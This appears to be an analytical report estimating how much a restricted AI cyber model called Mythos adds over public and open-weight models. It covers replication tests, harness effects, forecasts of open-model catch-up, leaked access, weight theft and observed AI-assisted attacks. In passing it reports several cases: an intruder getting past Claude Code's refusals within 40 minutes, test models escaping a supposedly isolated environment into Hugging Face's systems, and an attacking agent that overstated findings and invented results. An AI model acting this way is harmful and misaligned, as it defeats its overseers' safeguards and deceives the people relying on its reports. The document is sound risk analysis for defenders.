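Outsiders who can't run Mythos can test public models on the flaws that Anthropic has published. If a cheap public model finds the same flaw, Mythos's ability looks less exclusive. Several researchers have tried this, but it is easy to read too much into their results, whether the public models succeed or fail.

### What a match can prove

Added capability is the restricted model's success rate minus that of the best tool already available. Nobody knows the second number exactly, because nobody has tried every public model in every harness. But if some public model succeeds in a fraction $c$ of its attempts at a task, the best available tool must do at least that well:

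$$C_{\text{best available}} \ge c, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta C \le C_{\text{model}} - c$$

A public model's success rate on a task is a lower bound on what anyone can do without the restricted model, so it limits how much the restricted model could be adding. If the restricted model succeeds 70% of the time and a public one 40%, the restricted model adds at most 30 percentage points. It may add less, because a better set-up using public models may exist.

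We learn much less from a failure to match. When $c = 0$, the inequality shows only that the best available tool succeeds at least 0% of the time. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) gives three explanations for a scan that reports nothing. The code may be clean, the model may have read the flawed code and missed the flaw, or the harness may have dropped the flaw before or after the model saw it. The scan's report usually looks the same in all three cases.

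Neither result sets an upper bound on the restricted model's abilities. A public model that reproduces a showcased flaw has matched the restricted model only on that example, and the restricted model may be capable of much harder tasks.

### AISLE's tests on isolated code

AISLE published its first tests within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement. For the FreeBSD flaw, it gave eight models the one function that contained the mistake and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. It also told them that the function handled credentials arriving over the network, and that a particular length came straight from the incoming packet. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

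All eight found the overflow. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder, because it depends on very large numbers wrapping round and becoming negative. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust. AISLE acknowledges that its prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

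AISLE also described FreeBSD's missing protections to the models and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. Their answers were often sensible. None of the models thought of the method Mythos Preview had used to fit its attack into a small space, though several proposed alternatives. AISLE didn't run any of them, so the test produced no exploit.

AISLE concluded from this that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". The forum commenter johnfn objected that what Mythos did was like searching a whole continent for gold, while AISLE's test was like pointing at one acre and asking whether it contained any.

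Another critic, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran its models three times on each version. The six models with complete results found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* saw this as terrible specificity, meaning the models were very bad at recognising safe code.

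That is a fair reading of these prompts, but repaired code is an unusually hard case because it looks almost identical to the flawed version. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) found something similar with small open models, which could distinguish vulnerable code from ordinary harmless code but could barely distinguish it from the patched version of the same code.

Small models did better than large ones on another AISLE test, which used a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Some small open models recognized that it isn't vulnerable, but most of Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.5 did not. Opus 4.6 later passed. The result is a good reason not to assume that one model is best at everything, but it is not very relevant to Mythos.

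### From one passage to a whole codebase

False alarms matter much more when a model has to search. Let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a flaw, $s$ the chance that the model flags a flawed function, and $f$ the chance that it flags a sound one. The share of its reports that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed and the model never misses a flaw. If it also flags two thirds of the sound functions, as in AISLE's test of repaired code, about one report in 670 identifies a real flaw. If a better harness cuts the false-alarm rate to 5%, about one in 50 does. The model finds every flaw in both cases, but only the second list is short enough that someone might review it.

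Knowing where a vulnerability is helps with exploitation too. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness that writes exploits for web applications. It succeeded on 4 of 25 applications by itself and on 10 when given the location.

A model can also read the right function and still miss the flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search 12 targets without telling them where to look. On average, a model inspected between 9% and 27% of a target's functions. According to its logs, each model had inspected 40 to 71% of the bug-originating functions that were missing from its reports, depending on the model. AISLE's perfect score on FreeBSD is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice a flaw among thousands of functions with no hint that anything was wrong.

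AISLE accepts most of this. It calls its first results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. They are therefore a lower bound only on recognising a flaw in a selected passage, which is much easier than discovering one.

### AISLE's follow-up

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, then tried a search without preselected passages. His *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model one file at a time. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. It can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it can't run anything.

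Fort first checked whether the scanner could find the known FreeBSD flaw when given the right 1,653-line file. Six models ran three times each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, they did not report it in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model from the first test, went from always flagging the repaired code to never flagging it, while its detections of the real flaw fell from three out of three to two. The set-up therefore caused part of the false-alarm problem.

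Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, mainly with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real and previously unfixed. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the same subsystem as the Mythos flaw, and the security team was investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. Model use for all the scans and tests cost under $100.

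This is evidence that cheap public models can find new flaws in important software, but it doesn't quite reproduce what Mythos Preview did. Fort argues that scanning the right file gives the same result as scanning the directory that contains it, because the scanner treats every file separately. That is true for detection, but in a full scan the known flaw would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40 reports that Fort examined, out of hundreds, and Fort doesn't say where it would have ranked. The scanner would also have missed most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system.

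The cost comparison is weak too. Fort contrasts GPT-5.4-nano's price of $0.20 per million input tokens with tens of thousands of dollars for Anthropic's FreeBSD finding. This compares a per-token price with the cost of a whole search, and the larger figure seems to come from Anthropic's OpenBSD work. The total of under $100 for Fort's own scans and tests excludes review time.

An independent attempt to repeat the work shows that a single run is weak evidence. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a second run made that conclusion less certain. A model that detects a flaw two times in three, as GPT-OSS-20b did in Fort's test, will miss it in one run out of three.

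The table shows how far AISLE's tests went.

| Task | First test | Follow-up | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the FreeBSD flaw in one function | 8 of 8 models | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Find it in one file | Not attempted | 13 of 18 runs | Not tested separately |
| Search a whole kernel for new flaws | Not attempted | Yes, with people reviewing the top reports | Yes |
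| Write a working FreeBSD exploit | Plans only | Not attempted | Yes |

Others have come closer to the last two rows. In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher built a harness that runs a search in fixed stages, then replicated showcased findings and discovered new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Praetorian's *FreeBSoD* describes how an employee of that security firm used Opus 4.6 to find real bugs in the FreeBSD kernel in a few days and produce two working exploits in a weekend. Praetorian sells a system for finding flaws. A skilled person guided the work, so the result is a lower bound on what an expert can do with a public model.

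AISLE later claimed to have tied with Mythos on the number of FreeBSD security advisories. It counted three for itself and three for Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, including one of Carlini's from just before the period it was counting. With totals this small, one advisory more or less would break the tie, and we don't know how much effort either side put in.

I think all this is good evidence that Mythos Preview added less capability in discovery than the launch suggested, at least for an attacker with some expertise. Epoch AI reached a similar view in June, citing AISLE and the curl scan as signs that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. There is much less evidence on exploit development, and none of it shows earlier models matching the browser exploits.

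### Separating the model from its harness

AISLE's claim that the system matters more than the model is a claim about the harness surrounding the model. Riegler and colleagues, at the Norwegian research institute Simula and other institutions, tested this by keeping the model the same and removing most of the harness.

One team wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type, along with harmless code that looked suspicious. The team used a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, which ran on a laptop. The full pipeline around it searched the source for known dangerous patterns and ran the program on inputs that the team had written by hand. A standard memory checker recorded the crashes. Several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the code and varied the inputs.

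| Set-up | Flaws found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting flawed lines the model identified | 2 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting crashes the model triggered | 0 |

The handcrafted inputs and pattern searches found seven of the nine flaws. Only one flaw was credited to the model's own reading of the code, and another part of the pipeline had already found it. Saying that a 1.2-billion-parameter model found every flaw would give it credit for conventional software testing.

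The team says its nine out of nine means little in itself, because it had adjusted the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws. One early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. The study shows that a single score for a model and its harness can badly mislead people about which of them produced the result. It can't show that a good harness makes up for a weak model, because it used only one size of model for this test.

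*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from much stronger models. It describes AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses by treating the harness as a program that an optimiser can rewrite. The paper is also the source of the 20% to 80% spread that Riegler and colleagues cite for one model in different harnesses. AgentFlow reached 84.3% on the same command-line tasks with Opus 4.6. Those tasks cover general computer work, so the fourfold spread may not carry over to hacking.

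The more relevant result is for Chrome, where AgentFlow used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to find ten zero-days, including two critical sandbox escapes. Google confirmed all ten. The search used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $65,000, which is too much for a casual attacker but which an intelligence service could easily afford.

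The choice of model still matters. In the Windows kernel study, Sol and Grok cost about the same to run, at $4,300 and $4,100, but Sol found 4.6 times as many distinct bugs. DeepSeek found 19 bugs to Grok's 25, but it had the lowest cost per bug, at $11. Some of these differences may come from the agent software, or harness, around each model. Cloudflare says that its approach centres on the harness, but it uses whichever frontier model is currently best rather than a cheaper one, which suggests that it thinks the model matters too.

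A comparison between a public model and Mythos should change one thing at a time. Running both in the same harness shows what the model adds. To measure the harness's effect, evaluators can run one model in two harnesses. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) uses both designs, comparing 24 model configurations in one harness and then varying the background information supplied to four of the models. It also helps to run the harness with no model, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the nine-out-of-nine result.

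### How far open-weight models lag behind

Replications depend on which flaws a developer chooses to publish. A broader method is to estimate how long public models take to match what closed models can already do.

For its July paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the closest results, and counted the months between their release dates. The tests were 70 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on its cyber range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

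The leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Capture-the-flag tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
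| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Capture-the-flag tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | None; worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row lies outside AISI's headline range. That range is best read as the gap for whichever open model is leading, which suits a threat estimate because an attacker can choose which model to use. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

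Two other sources give roughly the same answer. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability, not just cyber ability, to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some of it by the summer.

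### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release. It was the first good chance to see whether an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit. By AISI's method, K3 was therefore about five months behind, in line with the earlier estimate. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint had averaged 22 steps in April, and three months later K3 had not reached that level.

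K3 completed one run in ten, only about three months after any model first completed one. This makes the gap look smaller, but when a model first succeeds depends a lot on luck and on how many runs the testers make.

K3 was further behind on exploit development. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24% but below the leading American models' average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The testers called their assessment preliminary and based K3's overall rating on ExploitBench alone. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

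### Forecasting when open models catch up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models were 4 to 7 months behind, one should have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. With the older gap of 6 to 10 months, the expected range would have been October 2026 to February 2027.

Both forecasts assume that open models repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, and AISI warned that its results did not predict this. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had instead stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up, matching Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

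The newest results favour the early forecast. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the gap is four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's cyber tests. An open model as good as Mythos 5 should therefore be at least about as good as Mythos Preview, so open models reached Mythos Preview's level on cyber ranges some time between July and November. The forecast of August to November looks right, and the date was probably towards the end of that period.

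The match with Mythos 5 is less certain than AISI's headline suggests. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on Doing Life, the first of the new ranges, and Mythos 5 in 2. With so few runs, either model could be much better than the other. Neither model completed Zero Energy, but that range is very hard, so their both failing doesn't show that they are equal. The other results from the three ranges also point to similar ability.

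Doing Life is a better test than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine on the Doing Life network runs real-time antivirus software and that the designers disabled weaker login methods. Both models used the same agent set-up without internet access. K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed hacking data before releasing the K3.1 Pro weights. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's online service, so its result applies to the downloadable version only if the service runs the same checkpoint. Even if the downloadable version is weaker at hacking, anyone who downloads it can train it further, and nobody can recall it.

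Open models have matched Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, but this doesn't show that they have matched it at writing browser exploits. AISI's new comparison covers attacks on networks, not exploit development, and in July K3 scored zero on complete exploits for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

The closed models have also improved. OpenAI's Astra models have solved Zero Energy, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scores about twice as high as Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench. If the gap between open and closed models stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model will match Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027.

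### Safeguarded siblings and rival models

A public model from the same developer can be a closer stand-in than any open model. Mythos 5 can almost certainly do anything Fable 5 does itself, since they share an underlying model. But if Fable 5 seems to fail at a hacking task, that doesn't show Mythos 5 would fail too, because Opus 4.8 may have written the answer.

Getting past the filter doesn't fully solve this, because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. A jailbroken Fable 5 could therefore do noticeably worse than Mythos 5, so a poor result from it wouldn't show what Mythos 5 can do. In the June dispute, the jailbroken Fable 5 was instead compared with weaker public models, which matched what it had done.

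A rival's public model can show that an ability isn't exclusive to a restricted model. In April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on The Last Ones, 17 days after it reported Mythos Preview's success. GPT-5.5's result couldn't show how much further Mythos Preview might go, and a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint soon did better.

AISI warns that the Astra models' results on Zero Energy do not reflect performance when the safeguards are on, so those results can't be used as the baseline for an attacker who has only a normal account.

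K3.1 Pro is different because AISI tested it as released and it refused nothing. Its score is direct evidence of the capability already available to attackers, although running a model this large on private hardware is expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", which appears to mean about three trillion parameters.

On small company networks with basic defences, the added capability of Mythos 5 has probably fallen from substantial in June to around zero in December. The added capability of Mythos 5.2 is probably still positive, but nobody has published a test comparing it with K3.1 Pro on the same range.

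## Moving from capability to likely attacks

Mythos 5.2 can probably still do things that no open model can, but it poses little direct threat to a hospital unless a hostile group can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups secretly have a restricted model and each attempts 20 attacks a year. If the model completes the technical work in 60% of attempts, and a fifth of those succeed against the real target, the groups carry out about five successful attacks a year. If 1,000 groups try equally often with an open model that completes the work in only 10% of attempts, and a fifth of those again succeed, they carry out 400.

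While it holds, a restriction can limit the direct threat even when $C$ is high, because it keeps down $N$, the number of attackers with access.

### How a restriction can fail

The simplest way to reach a restricted model is to use somebody else's access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

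The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later when the story came out. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

David Lindner of the firm Contrast Security told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess. An intelligence service could probably recruit or hack a contractor too, but the forum case isn't evidence that one did. Lindner's other point, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, is stronger. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $q$ of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

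$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With an assumed $q$ of 0.1%, the chance is 18% for 200 people and 86% for 2,000. An estimator should therefore expect some unauthorised access and ask how long it lasts. Anthropic can inspect an account's traffic and cut the account off, but the forum group kept access for at least two weeks. An attacker asking for exploits might have stood out more or looked like any other Glasswing user.

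Anyone who stole the model's parameters, or weights, would escape all of those controls, because Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off a private copy. Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, so this route suits an intelligence service better than a ransomware gang. It is also the hardest route for outsiders to rule out, since a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might not notice. An estimate therefore has to include some probability of theft even if no case is publicly known.

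Safeguards on the public version can also fail. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. A single skilled intruder directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly. Claude Code refused at first, but 40 minutes later the intruder had got past the refusals and was attacking live systems. In June, Amazon's researchers also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

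A model can also reach real systems without an attacker. In July, several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski dispute the common press description of the models as having gone rogue. They argue that the models followed their instructions, and that people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

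Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases, including OpenAI's, the models used basic means such as exposed credentials. The threat expression counts only deliberate attacks, so an estimator has to add accidents like these separately. How often they happen depends on how many tests people run and how well they isolate the tests.

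### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

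People disagree about how much using US models to train their own has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Restricting access to Mythos makes it harder to distil, because distillation requires many answers and few accounts can supply them. But anyone who pays for Fable can get ordinary programming answers from the same underlying model. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skills to general improvements in coding and reasoning. A competitor's model trained on Fable's programming answers might therefore gain some of those skills even if none of the answers contained an exploit, though it is unclear how much would carry over.

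The advisory came out before Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so it doesn't show whether distillation helped that model match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. But once anyone can download an equally good model, however its developer made it, restricting the original no longer reduces $N$ for the abilities the two share.

### What the head start bought

The restriction gave defenders more time against some abilities than others. GPT-5.5, which scored close to the restricted model on AISI's first tests, was on sale by the end of April, though with safeguards. Open models caught up at attacking company networks three to seven months after the Glasswing launch. Defenders may still have a head start on browser exploits.

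Some defenders used the time well. By 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. It had started before the launch, and it has a large security team that knows the Firefox code.

Volunteer maintainers were much slower. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's open-source ledger, about 0.6% of the findings. That percentage understates their progress because the findings include duplicates and unconfirmed reports. A better measure would be the share of confirmed and reported flaws that maintainers had fixed.

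Neither the Firefox figure nor the ledger total gives the typical time from report to fix. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days, so a maintainer who received a report in early July could have left the flaw unfixed until mid-November without missing the deadline. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro's weights by then.

A fix protects people only after they install it, and in the meantime it can help attackers. Comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. If an organisation takes $t_{\text{install}}$ to apply a fix and attackers take $t_{\text{exploit}}$ to work out an attack from it, the organisation is exposed for

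$$E=\max(0,\;t_{\text{install}}-t_{\text{exploit}})$$

Suppose an organisation installs fixes after 14 days. If attackers need ten days to build an exploit, the organisation is exposed for four. In Anthropic's June experiment, the slowest of Mythos's eight Windows kernel exploits took about 5.7 hours. If attackers could work that fast, the organisation would be exposed for nearly the full 14 days.

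This creates a problem for the head start. When Glasswing partners fix thousands of flaws, they protect customers who update quickly, but the published fixes also give attackers clues for targeting customers who don't. Restricting the model delays these attacks only until attackers have another model that can turn fixes into exploits.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for many fixes, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Those totals cover flaws found by any means, not just those found by Mythos.

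Old systems often get no fixes because their makers no longer support them. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as running outdated equipment and delaying upgrades. For these systems, $t_{\text{install}}$ has no upper limit, and the head start helps only if their owners use it to replace or disconnect them.

Defenders can also stop an attack by noticing it. The NCSC has found that attacks run by AI agents are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later tools may be stealthier. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, because autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on.

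The NCSC's annual review is more optimistic about the long run. The agency expects defenders to keep a structural advantage if they invest, because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. This is compatible with Chismon's view, which was about the short term. In an early sign of investment, a British government trial of AI scanning, planned to last four weeks, expanded into live systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical.

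### Attacks observed so far

The best-documented campaign run largely by AI came before Mythos Preview. Anthropic detected it in September 2025, disclosed it that November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators told Anthropic's coding agent it was doing defensive testing, then gave it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The agent attacked about thirty organisations and got into a few.

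If "a small number" means three to five, a well-resourced group using a commercial model compromised 10 to 17% of its targets. The agent overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. The campaign shows that an AI agent can run most of an operation, but it is weak evidence about Mythos, which may be more capable and more reliable.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity, according to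 *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the annual review, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Both statements can be true if attackers are switching to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, since AI-assisted attacks would then rise more than the total. The later statement may also include reports that had not arrived by early November.

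Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of attacks, because one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

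On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). A warning like this is good evidence that attacks are happening, but it isn't enough by itself to estimate how many succeed or how much AI contributes to the attacks.

None of this evidence ties an attack to Mythos. The NCSC's explanation mainly involves models that anyone can get. Resold access could in principle include a restricted model, but nothing in the NCSC's description suggests that this has happened. The autumn attacks are therefore evidence about what attackers can already do without Mythos. They raise the total threat, but also the baseline against which to measure what Mythos adds.

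Investigators might not recognise an attack that used Mythos. CSIS points out that AI can remove the language errors and coding habits that help analysts identify attackers, and investigators might not be able to tell from the exploit code which model wrote it. They could find out from the developer's logs, unless the attacker had stolen the weights and run the model elsewhere.

### Does a lack of catastrophe mean the danger was exaggerated?

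Some critics argued in the spring that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, there would have been a disaster by then. Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated* that safeguards might be working, breaches might still be hidden, or criminals might be slow to change their methods. Mythos may also have been far ahead, so attackers had nothing comparable.

A likelihood ratio shows how much the quiet months should count. Let $u$ be the chance that a hostile group obtained the model and used it during the period. Let $d_H$ be the chance that this use would have caused a visible catastrophe if the model is highly capable, and $d_L$ the chance if it is only modestly capable. Then

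$$\frac{P(\text{quiet}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{quiet}\mid\text{low})}=\frac{1-u\,d_H}{1-u\,d_L}$$

If the ratio is near 1, the absence of observed attacks is almost no evidence about the model's capability. The table uses invented values of 60% for $d_H$ and 10% for $d_L$, and starts from a 50% belief that the model is highly capable.

| Chance of hostile use, $u$ | Quiet if highly capable | Quiet if modestly capable | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
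|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 99.5% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 25% | 85% | 97.5% | 0.87 | 47% |
| 100% | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

Because access was tightly restricted, a spring with no publicly known catastrophe should barely have changed anyone's mind. Even if hostile use were certain, the lack of public catastrophes would be weaker evidence if some breaches stayed hidden. If only half of the catastrophes became public within the period, $d_H$ and $d_L$ would fall to 30% and 5%, and the belief in the last row would be 42% instead of 31%.

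The critics' argument gets stronger as access spreads. Anyone with enough hardware has been able to run K3.1 Pro since November, so $u$ is now close to 1 for a model that roughly matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks. If 2027 passes without serious damage from such models, that will be real evidence that range results overstate the danger to actual companies. It would be much weaker evidence about browser exploits, where open models may still be behind.

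There are better reasons to think some people exaggerated Mythos's abilities. In April Wiblin described it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", and later withdrew the line. Finding serious flaws in every major system doesn't mean the model can combine enough of them to break in, and iPhones are especially hard targets. Wiblin thought there was about a 50% chance that Mythos's cyber abilities had been overstated, but did not consider the lack of disasters strong evidence either way.

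### Old weaknesses or a new regime

CSIS argues that attackers already have what they need. It considers fears of autonomous attacks with new zero-days understandable but misplaced, because AI is mainly making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Intruders who can log in have little use for a browser exploit. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions involved no malware, and weaknesses in identity controls, such as stolen passwords, mattered in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations.

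A week after the Mythos launch, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) similarly told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. But they wrote that AI was becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, likewise expected frontier models to change the threat considerably. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that the change would take months, not years.

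In November the UK's NCSC seemed closer to CSIS's view, when Horne said that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us". The NCSC took a more urgent tone on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, released after AISI published the Zero Energy results and summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It expected open models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, and said that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

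The NCSC also said that the results didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. Its advice was mostly familiar: to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, install fixes "within hours (rather than days)", and replace internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Its November and December statements don't conflict, because the first described attacks it had seen and the second mainly described what models could do in a test.

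I think both sides are largely right, but about different targets. A company with default passwords is already easy to break into, so Mythos adds little to its risk. Cheap open models still increase that risk by raising the number of attempts. A bank that patches quickly and protects its accounts well gives an ordinary criminal few ways in, so a model that can find a new flaw and write the exploit could make much more difference there.

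The difference also depends on the attacker. CSIS cites the security firm CrowdStrike's judgement that moderately resourced groups, such as ransomware gangs and North Korean state hackers, will probably gain the most. They know enough to check a model's work but have lacked the staff to operate at scale. Beginners often miss the model's mistakes, and the best intelligence services could already do much of what the model can do. An estimate that averages over all attackers and targets would hide these differences.

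The main weakness in the argument that attackers will keep using existing methods is that its figures date from when new exploits were scarce and expensive. Intruders used stolen passwords in 2025 partly because they were cheaper than exploits. If exploits become cheap too, and companies improve their login security, attackers may change their methods. A rise in the share of investigated break-ins that used a zero-day, or an exploit built within hours of a fix, would be a sign of this shift. In November, the NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, which suggests that the shift had not yet begun on a scale it could see.

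## Combining the evidence into an estimate with stated uncertainty

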